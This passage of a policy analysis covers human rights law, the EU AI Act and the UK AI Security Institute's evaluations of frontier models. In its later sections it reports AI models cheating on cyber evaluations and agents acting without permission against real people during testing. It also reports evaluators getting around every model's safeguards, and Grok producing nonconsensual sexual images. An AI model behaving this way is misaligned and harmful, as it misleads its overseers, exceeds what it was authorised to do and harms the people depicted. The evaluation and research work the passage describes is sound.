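Some lawyers would tell Costa Rica that no new scale is needed because mass death is already a human rights matter. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects life. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, interprets that article in *General comment No. 36* (2019). General comments do not bind states, but courts and governments often rely on them. This one calls life "the supreme right", and no state may suspend it, even in an emergency. That is a stronger claim than OHCHR's view that all rights are equally important, and it gives a rights-centred scheme a reason to put mass death first.

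The argument has four steps:

1. A state must pass laws or take other measures to protect life from foreseeable threats, whether they come from the state or from private actors. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) singles this out as an expansion of the duty to protect. The Committee adds that a state can breach the duty even if nobody dies.
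2. A state must also act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including their acquisition by non-state groups.
3. An AI model that supplied missing expertise could help such a group acquire a weapon.
4. A state that could foresee this and did nothing would therefore breach Article 6.

Several nuclear-armed states resisted the second step, telling the Committee that weapons of mass destruction lay outside the Covenant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD*. A UN Human Rights Committee record shows that the Committee's chair also reminded members during the drafting that the comment was about the right to life, not about such weapons. But the states' objection mattered most for their own arsenals, and the AI argument depends only on the narrower duty to keep these weapons from non-state groups. The Security Council, where five nuclear powers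 hold vetoes, had already required every state in 2004 to adopt laws for that purpose.

The fourth step depends on foreseeability. When the Panel released its report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). A lawyer could cite that sentence against a government that later pleaded ignorance. However, governments know about the danger without knowing its size. The Panel says that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

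The European Court of Human Rights has defined in the most detail what a state must do about a known danger. It applies Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects life in the Council of Europe's member states. In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), it held that the authorities must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life, provided this does not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) added a duty to regulate dangerous activities in advance, through rules on matters such as licensing, supervision and public information.

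In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights applied Article 2, the right to life, to pollution in the Terra dei Fuochi ("land of fires"), a part of Campania where criminal groups had dumped and burned waste for decades. About 2.9 million people live there (Sommardal, 2025, *A Landmark Judgment*). The Court decided *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), a climate change case sometimes grouped with such rulings, mainly on the right to private and family life.

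| Case | Danger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Osman* (1998) | A teacher fixated on a pupil shot the boy and killed his father | No violation: the police had no sufficient warning of a real and immediate risk |
| *Öneryıldız* (2004) | Methane exploded at an Istanbul rubbish tip and killed 39 people | Violation: an expert report had warned of the danger two years earlier |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024) | Heatwaves threatened older women | Violation of the right to private and family life; no ruling on whether Article 2 applied |
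| *Cannavacciuolo* (2025) | Illegal waste polluted land across Campania | Violation: Italy had not dealt diligently with a known danger |

The *Cannavacciuolo* judgment also shows that a human rights court can order prevention as well as compensation. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), Italy has two years from the date the judgment becomes final to introduce a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform. Similar measures for AI might include a national testing programme and a register of dangerous incidents.

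None of these cases concerns AI, however, and the Court has no power over the United States or China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The United States is a party to the Covenant, and China has signed but not ratified it.

### Causation and unknown victims

Suppose a group kills thousands of people with a pathogen after a chatbot answered some of its questions. The government could argue that its failure to regulate chatbots did not cause the deaths, because the group chose to kill, a supplier sold it equipment, and a textbook might have taught it the same things.

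In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court asked whether reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. The Court does not ask whether the deaths would have happened anyway. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the applicants did not have to prove that the pollution had caused a particular illness. Heri (2025) calls this a risk-based approach to causality, and *The Case of Cannavacciuolo et al. (ECtHR)* (2025) describes it as a precautionary approach that lowers the burden of proof.

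In Campania, though, the waste was already in the ground and people were living beside it. For an AI model, the closest equivalent would be a measurement of how much the model would help an attacker, which HUDERIA lacks. If the model gave almost no help, regulation would have had no real prospect of preventing the attack, and the state would not be at fault.

The *Osman* test is also hard to apply to a future epidemic, because it refers to a risk to "an identified individual or individuals" and nobody can name the victims in advance. The Court has relaxed this requirement in later cases. In *Kotilainen v. Finland* (2020), a student had shot ten people dead at his college. Police officers had interviewed him about his online posts shortly before and let him keep his gun. They had no reason to expect an immediate attack on any particular person, so Finland did not fail the *Osman* test, but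 the Court held that they should have taken the gun as a precaution. This is probably the closest precedent for a dangerous AI model, because the state failed to restrict access to a means of killing and the potential victims were unknown.

Finding someone who could bring a case before an attack is harder, because an applicant must show that the state's failure affects her personally. According to the European Court of Human Rights' legal summary of *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court rejected the claims of associations and of people who lived outside the officially listed municipalities. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, it rejected the individual women's claims but let their association sue, for reasons specific to climate change. A global epidemic would threaten almost everyone, so no applicant could easily show that she was in special danger.

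A state can have a duty that nobody can enforce in court. The UN Human Rights Committee periodically reviews the states parties' records and doesn't need a victim to do so, and a parliament can act on the duty without a lawsuit. But neither has the force of a judgment, and a government that preferred to do nothing could receive a critical report from the Committee and still not act.

### Future people and low probabilities

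Many philosophers also care about catastrophic risk because of the people who would never be born. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war that killed everyone would be much worse than one that killed 99% of humanity, because it would also destroy humanity's future. Human rights law takes little account of this concern. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court said that states owe their Convention duties to people now alive, although it considered the burden on future generations when it let the association sue. The UN Human Rights Committee mentions future generations in General comment No. 36, but in connection with environmental damage.

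For most of the risks governments discuss, this gap makes little practical difference. A pathogen released in the next few years would kill people alive today, and their right to life is enough to justify preventing its release. The gap would matter if a government had to choose between a small reduction in the risk of extinction and a larger reduction in the risk of an attack that killed millions. Under a rights-centred scheme, the government would count the people who would die in each case, while under a catastrophe-centred scheme that followed Parfit, it would give extinction far more weight.

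Low probability is the more serious problem for the argument. It is hard to call a one-in-a-million chance of mass death a "real and immediate risk". In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court said Article 2 requires a danger that is serious, genuine, sufficiently ascertainable and somewhat close in time to the harm. The Court first accepted such a risk from widespread and complex pollution in *Cannavacciuolo*, but that pollution was already reaching people.

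Supporters of the argument can reply that, under *Öneryıldız*, a state must regulate an inherently dangerous activity before any particular accident is imminent. Governments require dam inspections before any cracks appear, even though dams rarely fail. On this view, the *Osman* test governs what the police must do about a specific threat, while the duty to regulate covers dangers that are improbable in any one year but would kill many people.

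The European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on whether developing the most capable AI models is a dangerous activity in the same sense as running a dam or a methane-filled rubbish tip. Evidence that these models can find flaws in software and that developers have difficulty controlling them supports the comparison. An argument against it is that the expert report in *Öneryıldız* identified a specific danger, methane at one tip, whereas most uses of a general-purpose model are harmless and scientists disagree about the rest. If the Court accepted the comparison, European states would have to regulate these models, but they would have wide discretion over the means, such as licences or compulsory tests.

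## The EU AI Act's prohibited and high-risk uses

Under the EU AI Act, a company rarely has to begin by estimating risk. Legislators judged in advance which uses of AI endanger health, safety or the rights in the EU Charter, and put those uses on lists. The company checks which list, if any, covers its product, and that determines its duties.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

Article 5 prohibits some practices. Article 6 classes other systems as high-risk and allows them with safeguards. The remaining systems need no mandatory risk controls, although some must meet transparency duties such as marking AI-made images. Fines for a prohibited practice can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, compared with €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties.

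The original prohibitions mostly protect dignity, equality and privacy. Nobody may use AI to manipulate people, or to exploit their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The bans on social scoring and on using biometric data to infer someone's race, religion or sexual orientation guard against discrimination. The ban on predicting purely from a profile that a person will commit a crime is based on the presumption of innocence. Privacy is the main reason for the bans on scraping the internet to build face-recognition databases, on reading emotions at work or school, and on live facial recognition by police in public places.

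Some of these bans have exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. An employer may monitor workers' emotions for medical or safety reasons. Most uses allowed under these exceptions are classed as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 6* gives two routes into the high-risk group. One is for AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under EU safety laws that require an independent check before sale. Software that stops a lift when something blocks the doors could be high-risk by this route, while software that only shortens waiting times would not be. The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

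| Area | Example of a listed use | Main rights at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising faces at a distance | Privacy, equality, freedom of assembly |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety controls for a water supply | Life and health |
| Education | Deciding who gets a university place | Education, equality |
| Employment | Filtering job applications | Livelihood, equality, privacy |
| Essential services | Deciding who receives benefits or credit | Social security, equality |
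| Law enforcement | Judging how reliable evidence is | Fair trial, presumption of innocence |
| Migration and borders | Helping to examine asylum claims | Asylum, equality |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges to interpret the law | Fair trial, free elections |

The welfare authority's fraud tool in the HUDERIA example would fall under essential services. A model that could help someone make a weapon is on neither list because both are lists of uses. The Act covers such models under separate rules on systemic risk.

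Only the listed uses count as high-risk, so a system does not qualify merely because a school or a court uses it. The Commission can add a use to Annex III if its risk is at least as great as that of the existing entries, but adding a prohibition requires a new law.

### When a listed system is not high-risk

Article 6(3) lets a provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, declare that a listed system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

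- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications.
- It improves finished human work, for instance by making a written decision clearer without changing the outcome.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grades, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions that a clerk will need.

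A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption from high-risk status. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work.

The provider can make this decision without anyone's approval, but it must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database before sale. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), national authorities can later reverse the decision and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid its duties. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after its deadline of 2 February. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

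Under the European Commission's draft, a provider has to show that its system's task fits one of the four conditions. The draft does not allow a separate estimate of risk, so the provider cannot argue that its system seldom harms anyone. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification either. This makes the provider's decision easier to check, because an inspector can see what a product does more easily than she can verify a probability.

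It also gives providers a reason to describe their products carefully. The European Commission anticipates this in its rule for general-purpose systems. An assistant counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes that use. Providers also cannot avoid the classification by dividing a system into harmless-looking modules, because authorities would assess the modules together.

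### A CV-screening tool, step by step

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores every job applicant from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter the top twenty. Annex III explicitly covers this tool, because its employment entry includes systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates. The European Commission justifies the entry by citing employers' power over applicants and the effect of hiring decisions on people's careers and livelihoods.

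The company cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption, even though the recruiter may ignore the scores. The tool influences who gets an interview, and it profiles applicants by predicting how well they would work. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, describes as exempt software that only organises CVs into a searchable database and software that schedules interviews. A program that helps an applicant improve her own CV falls outside the high-risk list because the employer does not control it.

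An employer might ask a general chatbot to rank the CVs to avoid using the specialised tool. If the chatbot's provider had properly excluded that use, the employer would be changing the system's purpose and would take on a provider's duties.

Article 9 requires the software company to manage risks throughout the tool's life. The company must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and update its estimates with what it learns after sale. It should remove risks through design where it can, then add controls, and give employers information and training.

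One obvious risk is that the tool may score women lower if the company trained it on past hiring decisions that favoured men. It may also penalise employment gaps caused by illness or childcare. A foreseeable misuse is that recruiters never look beyond the top twenty applicants. Suppose that in a test with equally qualified applicants, the tool shortlists 20% of the men and 12% of the women, and after a redesign it shortlists 18% and 17%. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but sets no numerical limit, so the company must decide whether a gap of one percentage point is small enough. The company also certifies its own compliance, because biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need an outside assessor.

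Privacy law makes it harder to test for bias against ethnic minorities or disabled people, because it restricts the data that the test needs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, added Article 4a to address this. A provider may use such data if no other data, including synthetic data, would work, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. The article also extends this permission to employers and other users of high-risk systems, who did not have it before.

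In the last step, Article 27 requires certain deployers (organisations that use a high-risk system) to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it could affect, what specific harms those groups face, who will oversee it, and what they will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. They then notify the national authority. Unlike HUDERIA, Article 27 has no compulsory step for consulting the people affected.

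The duty covers few employers. The European Commission's *Article 27* limits it to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services.

| Employer using the CV tool | Must it assess the impact on rights? |
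|---|---|
| City council | Yes |
| Private hospital | Probably, because it provides healthcare |
| Supermarket chain | No |
| Bank | No, although it must do so for its credit-scoring system |
| Recruitment agency for private firms | No |

Two applicants could therefore be turned down for a job because of the same fault in the same tool, but only the council would have considered the danger to applicants' rights in advance. The supermarket must still train the staff who oversee the tool, monitor how it works, keep records and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Data protection law may require a separate assessment. But the AI Act doesn't oblige the supermarket to work out which applicants the tool could harm, and most jobs in the EU are with private companies.

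### Measuring risks to rights

Both the software company and the council have to assess risks to rights, but the Act's definition of risk in Article 3(2) is little help. It combines the probability of harm with its severity, which suggests a calculation, while lawyers usually apply a test to decide whether a limit on a right is justified. Under Article 52 of the EU Charter, the limit must have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. An employer that rejects a woman because of her sex has discriminated against her, even if it treats the next thousand applicants fairly.

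Some legal scholars conclude that rights cannot be measured, an objection that Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) take as one of their starting points in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. A loss of privacy often leaves no visible trace, and two people may experience the same intrusion very differently. There is also no obvious unit of measurement, since euros are suitable for harm to property but not to freedom of expression. In 2021 the Commission accepted that it could not put a monetary value on the Act's effects on fundamental rights.

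Courts sometimes award money for breaches of rights. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded a man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data to a country outside the EU. But compensating a person after a breach does not imply that a company may plan a thousand such breaches if the benefit exceeds €400,000.

Probability is also a problem because it depends on how the event is defined. Suppose the CV tool handles 200,000 applications a year and wrongly rejects one applicant in 10,000 because of a disability. The chance for each application is 0.01%, which sounds negligible, but the chance of at least one such rejection during the year is almost 100%, and the expected number is 20. All three figures are correct, so a company could report any of them.

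*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing risk through structured argument. An assessor works from general scenarios to specific ones, identifies which rights each scenario would promote or damage, and decides which should prevail. Her conclusions are "defeasible", meaning they stand until a better argument defeats them. She might find it acceptable that the CV tool rewards unbroken experience, then change her mind on learning that most of the gaps come from maternity leave. Judges reason in a similar way, but two careful assessors could disagree, and an inspector would struggle to show that either was wrong.

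Gasiola, Cen and Zufall keep the measurement and make it part of a two-step legal balancing test. In the first step, an assessor weighs the harm to rights against the purpose of the system, which gives the risk that would exist without regulation. Emotion recognition at work, for example, is just as intrusive when an employer uses it for safety, but the better reason moves it from prohibited to high-risk. In the second step, the assessor weighs how much regulation would reduce the risk against the burden on companies and authorities. The result is a ban, a set of safeguards or no action.

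For severity, Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead of pricing them. Courts already do something similar whenever they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case. They also argue that severity should come first. The simplest way to combine the two factors is expected risk, which is probability multiplied by severity, added up over all possible harms. This can hide a harm that is extreme but unlikely:

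| System | Severity (0–100) | Probability | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1% | 0.9 |
| B | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |

A regulator who used expected risk with a threshold of 1 would regulate B and ignore A. A regulator who put severity first, with a cut-off of 50, would investigate only A.

Gasiola and colleagues find that the Act itself puts severity before probability. The ban on live facial recognition applies no matter how rarely the technology leads to a mistake, and Annex III lists uses that could have severe effects. Probability comes second, as in the ban on manipulation, which applies only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely. This reading agrees with the UN Guiding Principles, which also rank harms mainly by severity. It fits the bans and Annex III well, but is harder to square with Article 6(3). They think a low probability of harm could take a system out of the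 high-risk group, whereas the Commission's draft guidelines allow this only under the article's four conditions.

The proposal also ranks harms without showing how much worse one is than another, so the ranking cannot be multiplied by a probability to calculate expected risk. Gasiola and colleagues would include expected risk as one of the factors to balance, and they suggest adding a coarse scale, such as low to very high. That scale would still not show how many stopped benefit payments are as serious as one death.

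Gasiola and colleagues' warning about "risk hacking" applies even if this problem is not solved. A company that chooses its own method can choose one that makes its system look safe. For instance, it could estimate probability only from harms it has observed, and then collect very little data. If it observed no harms, it would estimate the probability, and therefore the risk, as zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend making estimates under several interpretations of probability, so that a convenient choice stands out. The Commission's narrow reading of Article 6(3) would prevent risk hacking of this kind at the classification stage, but it would remain possible under Article 9, where the company that makes the CV tool estimates the risks itself.

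### Grok and the new bans

Lists have a different weakness, which is that legislators can overlook a use. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Most of the pictures were of women, and some were of children. X restricted the feature in January after protests in several countries, and the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

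Neither Article 5 nor Annex III mentioned such images. A system that produced them could fall into the least regulated group, even though the harm to the people pictured was severe and obvious. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law firm Cuatrecasas' account of the 2026 amendments, the Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not ban them either. The member states added a ban in March 2026, and the European Parliament proposed its own version. The recitals refer to "nudification" applications without naming Grok, but the timing suggests that the episode helped prompt the ban.

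Ireland supported the new prohibitions, but Finland told the Council of the European Union that adding them would slow the amendments down and make the rules less predictable.

The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. The other covers child sexual abuse material but allows lawful work such as police investigations and safety testing. A provider breaks the rules if it sells a system for either purpose, or if a system's design or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to make the material. Someone who does so privately is not a deployer under the Act, so stopping them is left to criminal law.

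The test for providers differs from the rest of Articles 5 and 6, where a system's purpose or use largely decides its class. Under this test, a general image generator can be illegal because of what it can produce and how weak its provider's safeguards are, which is close to how security agencies think about dangerous models. A scheme based on rights can therefore regulate capabilities when the harm is clear enough.

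Legislators also justified the bans without estimating probabilities. The European Union acknowledges that the bans limit freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. It defends them as proportionate because they cover only realistic images of identifiable people, make an exception for consent, and require reasonable safeguards where the system has another purpose.

### The delay to the high-risk duties

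The same regulation postponed most of what a high-risk classification requires, including Articles 9 and 27.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-made content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The European Union gives practical reasons for the delay. Technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The EU argues that keeping the original date would have raised costs sharply and risked the rules not being introduced effectively. In the CV example, the company would have had to decide without an agreed standard whether the remaining bias was acceptable, and it might have had no national authority to consult.

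One argument against the delay is that applicants must wait sixteen months longer for protection, even though companies already use such tools. Another is that it rewards the governments and standards bodies that missed their deadlines. Applicants keep their rights under equality and data protection law in the meantime, but those laws mostly help people who already suspect that something went wrong.

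Article 111 creates a less visible problem by exempting systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If the software company sells its first copy of the CV tool in November 2027, it can still sell the same version to new customers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Public authorities that use such systems must comply by August 2030, but private employers have no deadline. How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Companies update most software often, so many tools may lose the exemption quickly, but providers have a reason to leave an old and possibly biased design unchanged.

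The regulation delayed the EU's main safeguards for rights but not the duties for general-purpose models, which include its rules on systemic risk. This is only weak evidence that the two framings compete, because the safety rules for products were also delayed, and the legislators who agreed to the delay added two bans that protect rights.

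## The United Kingdom's focus on dangerous capabilities

The UK government began in 2023 with the most capable models and the worst things people might do with them, and the country has no equivalent of the AI Act's lists of uses. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction to the meeting it held at Bletchley Park that November, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This standard rises as models improve, so a model leaves the category when better ones overtake it, even if its own capabilities have not changed.

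Officials chose to focus the summit on misuse, such as a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control. They left bias, discrimination, misinformation and mass automation to other forums, including the Council of Europe, and to domestic work under a white paper on AI regulation. They denied that they were minimising these harms and wanted the summit to complement the other efforts. The British scheme therefore started from the view that the human rights and catastrophic risk framings are compatible, which holds only if somebody addresses the harms that the summit left out.

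At the summit, twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which mentions human rights three times. The governments welcome efforts to "protect human rights and fundamental freedoms", hope that AI will help "realise the enjoyment of human rights", and list "the protection of human rights" first among many issues that need attention. They also warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The agenda at the end deals only with frontier AI, through shared evidence and national policies on safety testing. Delegates did discuss disinformation and the worsening of existing inequalities, according to a government statement in the UK Parliament record.

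### The AI Safety Institute's first remit

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gives it the task of exploring all the risks of new models, starting with social harms. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which sets out the remit in detail, lists four areas for early tests:

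- Dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that also help attackers, for example in biology, chemistry, hacking or disinformation.
- Societal impacts, including privacy harms, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, manipulation and damage to democracy.
- The strength of a system's safeguards and security.
- Loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

A welfare ministry could have used findings from the second area. The institute also considered developing techniques to check training data for bias. But it was never a regulator. It would not certify any system as safe, and the companies still decided what to release.

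### The change from safety to security

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as its concerns, and created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The new remit covers security and serious crime, which is wider than catastrophic risk because crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse do not cause mass casualties.

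In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) gave two reasons for leaving bias out. First, he said the new name reflected what the staff had "always focussed on", and that their work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Second, he said his department dealt with these issues elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance (methods for checking that systems are trustworthy).

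The 2023 remit only partly supports the first reason. The institute's original testing priorities included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and privacy harms, but not freedom of speech. MPs asked Matt Clifford, who had prepared the summit as Sunak's representative, whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," he replied, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

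Kyle's account fits the institute's published work better. The institute's first technical results, in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry, biology, autonomous agents and safeguards. No title in the AI Security Institute's index of posts since February 2024 mentions bias or discrimination, before or after it was renamed. Titles are rough evidence, since a post about another test may also cover bias. Still, they suggest that the change removed a task the institute had promised to do but had done little about.

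Since the change, the institute has continued to study other social harms, including how chatbots persuade people, whether they mislead voters, and whether they disclose that they are machines. These subjects concern a model's power over its users, so they fit a programme built around capabilities more easily than unfair decisions about benefits do.

The second reason depends on what the other programmes do. Kyle said that one supports developing remedies for bias and the other promotes safe adoption across the economy. Neither description includes testing the most capable models for discrimination before release. A ministry that wanted such a test would have to run it itself or rely on the developer's test.

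The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports the objection of Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society. He was troubled that the government had explicitly cut bias from the remit, and said it was unclear whether any plan remained to deal with the harms it had promised to tackle. He also pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. (In 2023 the government had named the Ada Lovelace Institute among the bodies whose work its tests of societal impacts would build on.)

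Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry. She welcomed signs that the renamed AI Security Institute might examine military uses of frontier models, which can have security holes and leak sensitive training data. But she feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear such systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. Her objection would still apply if the government restored bias to the AI Security Institute's remit, because the body relies on companies for access to the models it tests.

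### From a hacking score to a risk finding

The AI Security Institute uses that access to study models' hacking abilities. In May 2026, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* set out a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need.

The staff assemble tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. They have timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and rely on specialists' estimates of the time needed for the others. Each model then attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. The staff use the success rates to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by the American company Anthropic, that length was 16 minutes.

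The institute then fit a curve to the best models' results over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the first rate and about 94 minutes at the second. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test was too easy to show its limits.

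For a more realistic test, the institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must attack in many steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps. Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. These networks have no active defenders, though, and the model starts with access to them.

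The institute concluded that such capabilities had a growing potential to cause real harm and that organisations should strengthen their security immediately. It did not estimate the probability of a successful attack or the damage one would cause. Those would depend on how many criminals try, how well their targets defend themselves and what the targets control. The institute acknowledges that its results cannot show how models would perform against defended systems. It measures only one factor in the probability, so using its results to assess risk requires judgement.

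Even capability is getting harder to measure. In July 2026, the institute reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. In one routine test that year, AI agents acted without permission against real people and organisations, so the testing itself carried a risk.

In biology, the AI Security Institute has come closer to a measurement that HUDERIA lacks, that of how much a model would help an attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet (the confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9). A feasible plan is still far from a working weapon, and the practical difference also depends on the starting point, because odds are the chance of success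 divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of people succeeded with the internet alone, the ratio would imply about 54% with a model, but if only 2% did, it would imply about 9%.

The institute also tests whether safeguards would keep such help from an attacker. It has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has examined, but the effort required varies. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later.

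### Equality, human rights and data protection law

These tests do not help a claimant whose payments stop because of a faulty fraud score. She has to rely on general laws, most of which are older than the fraud-scoring systems.

The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers, service providers and public bodies in Great Britain to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and disability. It also forbids indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. With the invented fraud tool, honest claimants born abroad were more than four times as likely to lose their payments. They could argue that this was indirect discrimination based on nationality or national origins, and the authority would have to justify the tool. Public bodies must also consider the effect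 on equality when they adopt such a system.

The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people enforce the European Convention on Human Rights in British courts, against public authorities and companies that carry out public functions. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition had breached human rights, data protection and equality law. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, the assessment of the data protection risks was deficient, and the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

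The Human Rights Act also covers the right to life, including a state's duties to protect people from known dangers. But it excludes a failure to propose legislation to Parliament, so nobody could use it to sue ministers for not introducing an AI bill. A claimant would have to take that complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, where it would be difficult to show that she was personally affected.

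Two regulators enforce parts of this law. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate suspected discrimination, issue notices, go to court and support other people's cases. It helped fund the claim of Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who lost his Uber Eats account after failed facial recognition checks. The company settled in 2024, so no tribunal ruled on the software. The data protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office, can demand information, carry out audits, order an organisation to stop using personal data, and impose fines. Parliament relaxed the rules in 2025 to let organisations automate more of their significant decisions, but they must tell the people affected and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention.

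| | AI Security Institute | Equality regulator | Data protection regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Dangerous capabilities | Discrimination and human rights | Personal data |
| Can it demand information? | No, companies cooperate voluntarily | Yes, in an inquiry or investigation | Yes |
| Can it stop a system? | No | Only indirectly, through notices and the courts | Yes, if the system uses personal data unlawfully |
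| Can it impose fines? | No | No | Yes, up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |

The institute has experts and early access to models but no power to compel anyone. Regulators have some legal powers, but the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* found that many lack the resources, powers and technical knowledge to deal properly with algorithmic bias and privacy. A discriminatory model could get past the experts best able to examine it and come to a regulator's attention only after somebody complained.

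In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, reached a similar view of the law. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. The committee's evidence included prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee also found that developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find the fault. These findings undermine Kyle's second reason, because the other parts of government that deal with bias leave gaps in which people have no redress.

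### The missing AI bill

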